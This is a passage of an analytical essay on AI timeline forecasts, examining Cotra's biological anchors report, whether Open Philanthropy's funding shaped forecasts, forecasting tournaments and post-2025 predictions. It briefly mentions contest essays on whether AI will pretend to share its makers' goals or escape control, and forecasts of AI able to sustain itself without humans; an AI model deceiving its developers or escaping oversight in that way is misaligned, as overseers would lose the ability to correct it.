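In the model, this omission matters about as much as the error in the growth rates. Davidson's feedback from automation brought the date forward by about six years, and Crox's new growth rates moved the same model's date by five or six. Shah had found a real gap, but most of its effect lay in the future, so it explains little of what happened between 2020 and 2025. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, and effective compute had already far exceeded the forecast. The feedback also matters less when everything else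 is fast. In Crox's central scenario, developers reach AGI by 2030 without it, and it brings the date forward by only one or two years.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, argues instead that the main error was in the requirement. It says that estimating the computation needed for AGI was the hard part, that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that Kokotajlo improved the model mostly by throwing the anchors out. Alexander had said the anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out. The arithmetic partly supports him. Replacing 3 × 10^34 FLOP with Crox's 2 × 10^32 makes the crossing four years earlier at the growth Cotra expected, but only two years earlier at the growth Epoch measured, because errors in the requirement shift the date less when growth is faster. Nobody has measured the requirement, though, so the claim that she got it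 wrong is still an opinion.

David Schneider-Joseph, who had also advised Crox, raised a subtler problem in a comment on Alexander's review. By his account, Cotra judged the technology of 2020 to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Alexander repeated the point in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had just missed it.

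This is a serious objection, because Cotra's model uses 2020 as its starting year. If the comparisons can't be used to distinguish 2000 from 2020, the starting point could be off by 20 years of progress, which is 2.4 orders of magnitude at her rate and 9.5 at Epoch's. Faster algorithmic progress makes the choice of year matter more and also makes the comparisons weaker support for it. The objection doesn't show which way the forecast was wrong. The problem it identifies also doesn't look much like the result of pressure, since Alexander says he hadn't heard the point before, even though people had argued about the report for years.

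### Whether she could have published an earlier date

Alexander concluded that one badly estimated parameter can ruin a whole project. A commenter under the review suggested instead that social pressure and the general mood had more or less determined the answer in advance. Even with a correct figure for algorithms, the commenter argued, Cotra would have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not to deceit.

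The main evidence for social pressure was that Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. She attributed most of the changes to thinking more and talking to people, not to events in the world. The commenter asked why reflection should happen to move her in the same direction as the mood. Carlsmith had also revised his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI in that direction. The commenter conceded that both revisions came before ChatGPT, which caused the biggest shift in mood of the period.

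Alexander replied that looking into the question had made him believe this less. The AlexNet study was the only one of its kind, so she could hardly have chosen another number. As far as he could tell, everything else in the model was more or less right. She had openly rounded towards slower progress, but he thought rounding the other way would still have left the forecast far too late.

She had more freedom than he claimed. Without the cap, using the AlexNet rate would have moved her date about six years earlier, and rounding up to one halving a year would have moved it about eight years earlier. The results would still look late in 2026, but they would have made noticeably different headlines in 2020. She also chose the cap, the weights on the anchors and the slowdown in spending. The commenter made a similar point by citing her 2022 revision, which listed about five reasons for a shorter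 timeline, none of which was simply that algorithms improve faster. A reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in several other ways.

But the freedom to choose an earlier date isn't evidence that anything stopped her from choosing it. She also had plenty of freedom in forecasting spending, and there she made a forecast that looked wild at the time. Another reader admitted in the same discussion that he or she had thought it was a mistake by a non-expert who didn't know the difference between venture capital and the much larger sums in debt markets. The reader conceded the point after the money came. If she had been avoiding ridicule, she would probably have lowered the spending forecast first.

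### What changed in 2022

In the revision, Cotra gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The 2036 figure, which had mattered most to Open Philanthropy's original case for AI, was up from 15% two years earlier. Her reasons for the change bear on the charge in different ways.

Part of Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040 came from setting a lower bar for what would count as transformative. That made the date earlier without changing what she expected to happen, so this part of the move can't show that her first answer was wrong or that anyone had pushed her towards it. It also makes the revision look larger than it was.

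**Short training horizons.** She came to think it more plausible that training on short tasks would be enough. The commenter's case is strongest here. She had already moved in this direction while writing the report, and she did so again in 2022. On her central values, a developer could afford the 10^31 FLOP needed for short-horizon training in about 2036, so giving that possibility modestly more weight could account for much of the revision. Forecasters who have fully weighed the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that she was adjusting too slowly, perhaps because the conclusion felt uncomfortable. But there were only two moves, and the second had an even chance of matching the first by luck.

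The speed of AI progress surprised her. That progress was external evidence, which is somewhat at odds with her description of the revision as mostly the result of reflection.

According to a passage by Alexander, reproduced on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra changed her estimate partly because she read Davidson's work on takeoff and found it convincing. This counts as talking to people, but Davidson had a model, and he described a feedback that hers lacked. Showing her a gap in her calculation is not social pressure. However, Davidson worked for the same funder, so the revision is not an independent check on the funder's views.

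She also listed reasons for expecting TAI later, including possible regulation and the enormous investment it would need. Someone responding only to social pressure would have had less reason to include them, though a careful writer might include them anyway out of habit.

The revision is weak evidence for the charge. Two of the four reasons for it involve new information or a new argument, and one changes the question. Only the move towards short horizons looks like Cotra drifting towards the views of people around her, and it fits an ordinary change of mind just as well. Anyone making the charge also needs to say whose opinion mattered. Sceptical academics and the wider public would have pulled her towards later dates, but several people close to her already expected AI sooner than she did, so wanting their approval in 2020 would have made her median earlier.

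According to the commenter, Cotra did not simply raise her rate of algorithmic progress, the estimate Alexander considers her largest error. That omission is more revealing than the changes she made. Davidson also kept the slow rate in 2023, though he knew of faster measurements. By then, a lack of data was a much weaker excuse than in 2020. This looks like the burden-of-proof habit that Karnofsky described in himself and Cotra in 2021.

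The habit of treating an early date as the claim that needs defending could be called social pressure, since people usually learn what needs defending from how others react. But the habit can also come from ordinary scientific caution, and it explains only part of the error.

So many of the errors may have made the date later for an innocent reason, which is that they shared a cause. To reproduce threefold progress in Davidson's model, Crox left the returns to research unchanged and raised the growth of the resources going into it from about 18% a year to 140%. If he was right to do so, both authors had mainly underestimated how many people and how much computing power would go into improving algorithms once AI began to attract money. That mistake would also help explain why training budgets grew faster than Davidson's model allowed. The errors' common direction would then be weak evidence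 of bias.

The version history of Cotra's spreadsheet would be better evidence than any of this. If she settled on a two-to-three-year halving time before the model produced a date, she could not have chosen it to protect that date. If she lengthened it after seeing a median in the 2030s, the commenter was probably right.

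## Did the funder's forecasts set what others believed?

Open Philanthropy may also have influenced the people who read its reports, and Yudkowsky believes it did. He claims that people adopted the funder's dates, that they did so because it had money to give, and that it rewarded those who agreed with it. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, readers could have adopted the dates because they respected the reports, and the funder could have given grants to people who already agreed with it.

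### Who relied on Cotra

The best evidence that people adopted the funder's views is a survey from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. It accompanied a post called *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, which includes example sentences for people to use. In one, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. In another, the speaker spends half an hour putting new numbers into Cotra's model and gets 2030.

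Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong responded, ranking the three people they deferred to most. They named Cotra and themselves at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, well ahead of the rest.

Many people in this community relied on Cotra, but they didn't necessarily believe her 2050 date. She had moved her median to about 2040 two months earlier, so anyone who deferred to her in October had presumably moved with her. People could also rely on several forecasters whose dates were far apart. One reader of the results admitted that even opinions that felt independent were heavily influenced by hearing Cotra say 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo say five to seven years.

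The respondents had chosen to take part, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because it sounds better. Nobody asked them what they had believed before Cotra's report. Nobody seems to have isolated the report's effect on anyone's timeline, which would require forecasts from the same people before and after September 2020. The forecasting website Metaculus keeps a history of its users' combined predictions, but GPT-3 had come out only three months before Cotra posted her draft, so either could have caused a change that autumn.

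A review of timeline models shows how much weight the reviewer thinks each model deserves, not how much it influenced what others believed. Still, Epoch AI, which had received millions from Open Philanthropy, gave less weight to Cotra's forecast than the survey's respondents did, and more to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In this case, a grantee relied on the funder's forecast less than the wider community did.

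Whether the report moved readers toward earlier or later dates depended on what they already believed. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one commenter recalled that a number of effective altruists had expected AI even later than the report did, and that Cotra's report argued fairly strongly against putting much probability after 2100. The commenter thought it had moved people in the right direction. But it would have pushed someone who shared Ord's median of 2034 toward a later date. Other respectable forecasts were also available to readers. Another commenter cited a 2017 paper that Finland's foreign ministry produced with Ord's Oxford institute as giving even odds of AGI before 2040.

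Cotra's method may have spread further than her forecast date. A participant remembered a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he stood on her shoulders. Kokotajlo confirmed that he thinks of his work that way. Someone else replied that his models obviously didn't build on hers and that the credit seemed weird. If Kokotajlo is right that his work built on hers, her report helped produce some of the best-known arguments for much shorter timelines.

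Participants also argued about how much a report like Cotra's should change anyone's mind. Shah had called its central comparison between brains and machines "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense", though better than the alternatives. A commenter replied that people can come up with crazy arguments for any date, so finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050. On this view, a detailed but improbable model should barely change someone's overall forecast.

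Shah agreed that this would follow if Cotra's model were merely the clearest one available. But he thought it had a medium chance of being a good general framework, and that it was more informative than guessing by intuition how far away AI is. A person who starts with almost no idea can reasonably learn a lot from a rough first estimate. Shah's position is a fair defence of people who changed their forecasts a lot in 2020, but a weaker one of anyone who simply copied the model's distribution, which he also regarded as a mistake.

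### Money or reputation

Shah guessed that people deferred to Open Philanthropy more out of respect than because of its money. He compared this with the deference Yudkowsky receives from his readers, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

The survey fits his guess. Respondents named Cotra, whom people mostly knew for her report, at least twice as often as Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI grants for years. If money had been the main reason, they should have named Karnofsky more often. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, who had no comparable budget, were in the same group as Karnofsky. The survey was anonymous, though, so it can't show what grantees felt able to say in an application.

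Money also mattered less directly, because Open Philanthropy could pay Cotra to spend more than a year on one question, and hardly anyone else had the time to produce a rival report of similar depth. Readers may have deferred to her only because of the quality of her thinking, but the funder's money had helped determine which in-depth work was available to them.

The employee who declined to give Shah an opinion was trying to limit this influence. But that precaution only works if grantees can't learn the funder's views some other way. Open Philanthropy had published long reports on the same questions, and by Yudkowsky's account some of its staff were less discreet.

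Critics have also described a broader pressure to conform. One who followed the funder's policy work thought it was an intellectual monoculture, where people checked with one another before saying or doing anything and criticised action more readily than inaction. Such a culture might well discourage a grantee from publishing an alarming forecast. But the critic was mainly describing how openly people could warn policymakers, and gave no example of a grantee who changed a forecast date.

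If the money came with such pressure, organisations that wanted to look independent had a reason to avoid it. Habryka has claimed that METR and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, mostly did so to limit conflicts of interest. He said ARC's conflict was between Christiano and Cotra.

The separation was incomplete. Another commenter counted METR among the funder's grantees, and Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on his list of people and organisations, directly or indirectly, in 2022. He also thought that avoiding the funder had a perverse effect, because ARC and METR absorbed so much of the money from other donors that Open Philanthropy had more control over who got the rest.

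METR's measurements have become a rival source of timelines. Shah said METR's work and the line of models that began with Cotra's had influenced him most. Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who had much more hands-on experience with AI. If Habryka is right about METR, at least some of this later influence didn't come from the funder's money.

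Open Philanthropy also paid several organisations to forecast or to study forecasting. In 2019 it commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023) analysed the forecasts' accuracy in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, published on the funder's website. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, a forecasting company, for an AI tournament with Metaculus. Its largest commitment in this group was two grants to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), recommended in December 2022 and totalling $6.3 million over three years.

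The organisations Open Philanthropy supported did not all make the same forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares forecasts from FRI's 2022 tournament with the values Epoch used in one of its models. The tournament's 90% ranges for spending growth and the speed of algorithmic progress did not overlap with Epoch's 80% ranges. Epoch extrapolated recent trends, while the tournament's forecasters expected a sharp slowdown. Open Philanthropy's support for both groups counts against the claim that it rewarded agreement.

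### The 2023 contest

Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy rewarded a particular kind of disagreement. He said it had "predictably" given all the prize money in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. He compared this to a regime that lets people criticise Stalin as long as they ask for two Stalins.

The contest was the successor to a much larger competition run by the Future Fund, a foundation that closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy invited essays on one of two questions:

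- How likely is AGI by January 2043?
- If AGI arrives by 2070, how likely is an existential catastrophe because people lose control of it?

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees. The funder kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to one judge's beliefs, but said its published work broadly represented the judges' views. It also gave the range of their estimates, from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of an essay's assessment depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts.

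There were 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners, who shared $225,000.

| Winner and subject | Prize | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow: what financial markets expect | $50,000 | Longer timelines |
| Pope: whether human evolution suggests AI will suddenly leap ahead and escape control | $50,000 | Lower risk |
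| Wheaton: whether AI will pretend to share its makers' goals | $37,500 | Lower risk |
| Freitas-Groff: how often comparable catastrophes and takeovers happen | $37,500 | Lower risk |
| Cohen: whether AI that learns by imitating people is safe | $25,000 | Lower risk, for one method |
| Bates: how to combine uncertain estimates of AI risk | $25,000 | Lower risk |

Yudkowsky was right about the direction. The judges gave $50,000 to an argument for longer timelines, $175,000 to arguments for lower risk, and nothing to an argument for shorter timelines or higher risk. (Freitas-Groff's title, which mentions only "Some Reference Class-Based Priors", is neutral, but Schukraft described the winners as more sceptical of AI risk than the funder, so it is counted with the others.) Open Philanthropy also gave FRI a separate $75,000 prize for its tournament, which the funder called the best recent challenge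 to its own view of AI, bringing the total for sceptical work to $300,000.

Some of the arguments were more limited than the labels suggest. Cohen's essay is about AI trained by imitation, and AI trained in other ways could still be dangerous. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued that people who expect either great wealth or extinction have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if markets expect transformative AI. Rates were too low to suggest that markets expected it. They concluded that either transformative AI is far off or the markets are wrong, but their argument does not show which. Barnett objected that news of transformative AI might make people more eager to invest, which would push interest rates down.

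Schukraft answered the charge of bias in advance, when a reader asked how far the funder had changed its mind. He said the judges had wanted the best challenges to their worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. But the judges' highest estimate for AGI by 2043 was about 45%, so a good argument for 70% would also have challenged all of them. His answer explains why the winners disagreed with the judges, but not why they all disagreed in the same direction.

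Whether that was suspicious depends on what the other entries argued. If half of the good entries were sceptical, all six winners would be sceptical by chance about once in 64 contests. If 80% were, it would happen about a quarter of the time. Sceptical essays may well have been more common, because the contest explicitly asked people to challenge an organisation known for worrying about AI, but nobody has published how many entries argued each way.

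A few losing entries are known, including arguments for both shorter and longer timelines. One reader called Hobbhahn's essay, which argued for shorter timelines than Cotra's, a highlight that deserved more attention. Hobbhahn turned out to be right about algorithms, so the judges passed over one of the better criticisms of their organisation's best-known forecast. Ted Sanders's losing essay argued that the hiring and valuations of AI companies implied AGI was far away. He complained that five of the six winners had written about risk and only one about timelines.

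Hobbhahn may have lost for an innocent reason. The judges were scoring how much each entry changed their beliefs, and the argument that 2050 was too late may not have changed them much, because Cotra and Davidson had both already published medians in the early 2040s.

The judges' standards also looked uneven to some readers. Several objected that Bates averaged people's estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives very low estimates more influence than a simple average does. Zach Stein-Perlman thought Bates's headline figure should have been the simple average, 9.7%. That is within the judges' range, so it would hardly have challenged them. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch defended the geometric mean but thought Bates had wrongly treated the steps towards catastrophe as independent. Schukraft had warned that the judges did not endorse every argument and sometimes rewarded a clear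 statement of a view they rejected.

The contest therefore gives Yudkowsky some support, though much less than he claims. It also counts against the opposite charge, that the funder wanted AI to look close and dangerous. A funder with that aim would not have spent $300,000 publicising people who said it was neither. The prizes don't seem to have changed much inside the organisation, since Schukraft said the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton".

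### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a better test of whether forecasters conformed to the funder, because many of its questions had answers. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's assumptions.

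| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Later doubling time of that cost | 2 years at first, longer later | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the computation needed, through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model and kept her estimate of the computation required, the median date for TAI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters themselves gave TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070, whereas the model with their inputs gave about 35%.

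If the superforecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they could have copied Cotra's $1 billion, which had been public for two years. Their figure was almost 30 times lower. The extra year in her forecast explains only a small part of the gap. They argued that the cost of the largest runs had held steady at around $10 million for years, that companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. By 2023, when Hadshar made the comparison, Epoch's estimate for the most expensive run to date had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024. (Cotra had lost confidence in her own number by then. In 2022 she lowered the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025.)

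The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the superforecasters were asked about image recognition, where she also thought progress would be faster. But their forecasts as a whole look like a separate attempt at the problem, with its own mistakes.

The experts were closer to Cotra on most of these inputs, by roughly a factor of ten. They were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup. About 42% had, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a figure from the full paper quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This pattern is consistent with the funder's views having spread through the movement, but also with people who already worry about AI going to meetups.

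Even so, the experts expected TAI much later than the funder did. They gave it a 16% chance by 2070, about the same chance Cotra had given it by 2036. They also put the chance of TAI-level economic growth by 2100 at only 10%. These two forecasts are inconsistent, so neither deserves much trust.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. On the cost of training runs, however, the experts lowered their forecasts considerably after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The experts had started nearer to Cotra's number, and talking to people with better forecasting records moved them further from it.

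Yudkowsky replied that the funder might have conveyed to the superforecasters, or to the institutions that organised them, what sort of disagreement it wanted. He argued that if he could predict which way the contest prizes would go, people who make a living from such work could have predicted it too.

The timing makes this unlikely. The tournament closed five months before Open Philanthropy opened its contest, and Schukraft says the funder had given no money specifically for the tournament. FRI received its $6.3 million two months after the forecasters had finished. FRI's leaders may have hoped for a grant, but for that to affect the results, dozens of superforecasters would have had to skew their answers to help someone else get funding.

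A commenter also pointed out that one could as easily argue the opposite. A funder anxious about its reputation might want superforecasters to sound more extreme than its own staff, so that the staff looked moderate. If the same motive could explain both alarming and reassuring forecasts, the forecasts are poor evidence of that motive. The commenter thought that the wider world, including superforecasters, had underestimated AI in the 2020s.

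Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He said he should give more weight to the possibility that the superforecasters had delivered "an honest terrible report", perhaps by following the usually reliable rule that nothing ever happens. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scored the questions that had resolved by 2025, includes climate results that fit that rule badly. Superforecasters had expected too much of some climate technologies, even though they had expected too little of AI. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

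As an example of a bad forecast, Yudkowsky said that a funder could hire superforecasters and get back a 1% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. A commenter asked for his source, having found in the forecasting tournament's full report that the superforecasters' 5th percentile for the event was 2025, which implied a chance of at least 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute later gave the superforecasters' probability for the actual outcome as 2.3%, and the experts' as 8.6%. The figures probably differ because the forecasters had predicted a year, so any percentage for 2025 depends on how it is calculated from their answers.

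Yudkowsky was right that the superforecasters had badly underestimated AI, though the number he gave was too low and he was wrong to describe them as hired by the funder for the purpose. Their forecast also did not echo Open Philanthropy's side. Christiano, who had long advised the funder, had put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky himself had said 16%.

None of this shows that the superforecasters deserved the deference some people gave them. Yudkowsky recalled effective altruists asking why anyone should believe his institute when they could believe such accomplished forecasters. FRI has since found no significant relationship between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and views on long-term risk, so a forecaster's good short-term score was not much reason to trust their view of long-term risk.

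### Steinhardt's forecasters

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, organised a set of forecasts that a commenter cited as an example of independent forecasters who also underestimated AI. Steinhardt corrected the commenter, saying that Open Philanthropy had paid for the forecasts. He guessed that the main effect of its involvement was that he used Hypermind rather than Good Judgment, a company known for its superforecasters.

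The forecasters predicted scores on four tests of AI, including MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt recalls that after the first year the true results were far into the upper tail of their predictions. The forecasters could win money for being right, so they had a direct reason not to adjust their answers to suit a funder.

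AI researchers had not expected the results either. Steinhardt said that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress, and he suspected that the median researcher would have done worse than he did. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Since people with no stake in the funder's opinion made the same mistake, it is hard to blame the poor forecasts on a preference for moderation among Open Philanthropy's staff.

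Steinhardt later wrote that the first results on MATH surprised nearly everyone, but that the better forecasters adjusted quickly and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. He registered his own predictions in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT made short timelines more respectable. More recent forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that one group's median predictions for 2025 were close on most tests. For example, they expected 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was again an underestimate, by 20 percentage points on a test of cybersecurity skills.

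## Was the 2050s median wrong?

People who accuse Open Philanthropy of bias, in either direction, assume that Cotra's date was wrong and that they know whether it was too early or too late. A commenter called titotal replied in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that nobody can yet call such timelines bad, because AGI hasn't arrived. TAI hasn't arrived either. But forecasters have learned a lot about AI since 2020, and many have moved their forecasts earlier. Whether 2050 now looks too late depends heavily on which event is being forecast.

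### What Cotra was forecasting

Cotra based her tenfold rise on the Industrial Revolution, when annual growth in world output rose from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so software counts as TAI only if it could raise that to 20–30%. At 20% a year, output doubles in less than four years. She called this a very extreme standard and noted that most economists thought even 6% implausible this century.

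Barnett quoted this passage to Yudkowsky in December 2025 when he defended the 2050 median. His own median for the same event was around 2045, though he offered no new model.

Two months later Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a date in the 2050s for AGI "no longer seems plausible". He put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and thought later dates now came mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. He and Barnett can both be right if AGI arrives in the 2030s and the economy takes another decade or so to transform.

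Some people use an even lower bar. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, reported that the writer Dean Ball had called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI. Cotra disagreed. By Ball's standard, a median of 2050 for AGI would be about 25 years too late.

Cotra counts software as TAI if it *would* raise economic growth tenfold when used everywhere it was profitable. TAI could therefore exist for years while actual growth stayed near 3%, because firms were slow to adopt it or governments restricted it. Even long after the forecast date, people may still disagree about whether her forecast came true.

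Alexander called her conclusion "twenty years too late", but he was comparing it with other forecasts, which change. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he set out to explain why experts' timelines had lengthened during 2025. By the time he published, Opus 4.5 had impressed so many programmers that opinion had shifted back toward shorter timelines. He also says that some people in the AI industry think superintelligence is 15, 20 or 25 years away. The longest of those estimates points to 2051, though superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI.

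### From AI that can think to an economy that doubles

Barnett and Alexander's dates fit together only if there is a long gap between AGI and explosive growth. Cotra now expects a short one. In a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she described three stages in the automation of any industry:

- *Adequacy*: machines can make some progress, however slowly, with no people at all.
- *Parity*: removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people.
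- *Supremacy*: the work would go faster without the people.

Farming has not reached even the first stage, because tractors do nothing without farmers. Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, or by about 2031. She thought the resulting systems would learn physical skills quickly, so automating the production of AI, from mines to chip factories, would mainly require building enough machines. She also warned that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median number of years they forecast.

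*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about how soon AI could become *self-sufficient*. Self-sufficient AI systems would have enough robots, factories and power plants to keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median was 50 years, and he put the chance within 20 years below 10%.

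Lee has written about robots for years and thinks they always take longer than people expect. Six years earlier, after watching a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed to work well, he wrote that such machines would soon be everywhere. The robot's maker has grown much larger since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thought it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with human abilities to 100 million cheap, repairable ones, and he did not think anyone had the first one yet. He also doubted that AI would have the unwritten knowledge of people who run chip factories. If those people all vanished, he said, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the machines from textbooks.

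Cotra replied that software limits robots more than hardware does. She expected companies to train AI on the factory workers' knowledge because doing so would be profitable, and expected smarter systems to work out the rest by experiment.

Lee's median isn't a forecast of TAI, because the economy could grow very fast while people still did some of the physical work. He thought AI might be able to run a society by directing workers through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But slow robots and slow factories would also hold back growth, so anyone persuaded by Lee has a reason to keep a late median for TAI, even if AI can do most office work by 2030.

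### Forecasts made since the end of 2025

Recent forecasts give different dates partly because they predict different events. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" forward by more than a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, though he called his guesses unstable. Cotra gave precise definitions with her January forecasts in Planned Obsolescence.

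| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Median mid-2028 |
| Redwood Research | AI fully automates AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra | The leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress | 10% by the end of 2026 |
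| Cotra | AI beats the world's leading expert in any field, at similar cost and speed | 5% by the end of 2026 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Over 50% within ten years |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median 50 years |
| Barnett | TAI as Cotra defined it in 2020 | Median about 2045 |

Only Barnett forecast the same event as Cotra's report, and his date is close to hers. The forecasts for 2028 concern software and research, which could change completely without the world economy growing by 20% a year.

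The strongest evidence in the table that 2050 was too late is Cotra's own forecast for self-sufficient AI, which she considers a late milestone. If TAI comes no later than self-sufficient AI, the probability she gives TAI by about 2036 has risen from 15% in 2020 to more than 50%. Karnofsky's estimate for the same year has risen by about as much. Neither new forecast is independent of the original one, but people defending their old reports would have had little reason to move so far from them.

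### Which parts of the 2020 distribution now look less likely

METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the system completes about half the time. In January 2026 the record for software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours by December. Wiblin wrote that by July the best systems often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test them.

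These results mostly count against the late part of Cotra's distribution. She had given a combined 35% of the weight to the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that even evolution's computation would be too little. Developers have since got AI to do day-long work with far less computation than any of these would require. That makes it less likely that present methods will stall until someone can afford a training run of 10^38 FLOP. If this evidence halved the 35% and the other anchors gained in proportion, the median computation requirement would fall by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude. At the growth rates Cotra expected, that would bring her median date forward by roughly four to eight years, to the mid-2040s.

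Alexander instead thought METR's results ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. But in Cotra's model, the horizon is how long each *training example* lasts, and her short-horizon anchor needs about 10^31 FLOP. At Alexander's own growth rate for effective compute, the largest runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, so nobody has tested that anchor yet. If the trend holds, a run will be large enough to test it in about 2028.

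The lifetime anchor is in more trouble. Its median was 10^28 FLOP, which developers have already passed on the same figures without producing TAI. Most of its 5% weight should therefore be gone, and with it some of the chance of very early arrival. (If algorithms have improved only half as fast as Epoch AI believes, the largest runs are still a little short of that anchor.)

Measurements of coding are also weaker evidence about messier work. Wiblin points out that METR's tasks have clear goals and that developers can check the results automatically, which makes the skills they test unusually easy to train. Even so, a system never completes about a third of the tasks at the limit of its time horizon, however often it tries. He contrasts these tasks with managing a café in Stockholm, a job given to an AI system. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, and the system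 ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. If an economy that doubles every four years depends on AI doing this sort of work well, the long-horizon anchor is still a serious possibility.

Christiano wrote in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021, presumably meaning that AI had advanced faster than in about 90% of the futures he had imagined. Wiblin quotes him as saying that there are no longer strong quantitative signs that TAI *isn't* coming soon, and that its arrival in one to four years would fit existing trends. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that TAI will arrive in that time.

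### Scoring a forecast before the event

Cotra's model gave TAI a 10% chance by 2031. If she is well calibrated, events she gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. TAI in 2030 would therefore surprise her but wouldn't contradict the forecast.

A fairer test compares the probability Cotra gave the actual outcome with the probability another forecaster gave it. Suppose a rival put the chance of TAI by 2031 at 50%, roughly Kokotajlo's view when he changed her inputs, while Cotra put it at 10%. If TAI arrives by then, a reader who had trusted them equally should favour the rival by five to one. If it doesn't, Cotra gave the outcome 90% and the rival gave it 50%, so the reader should favour Cotra by only 1.8 to one, a much smaller shift than an early arrival would cause.

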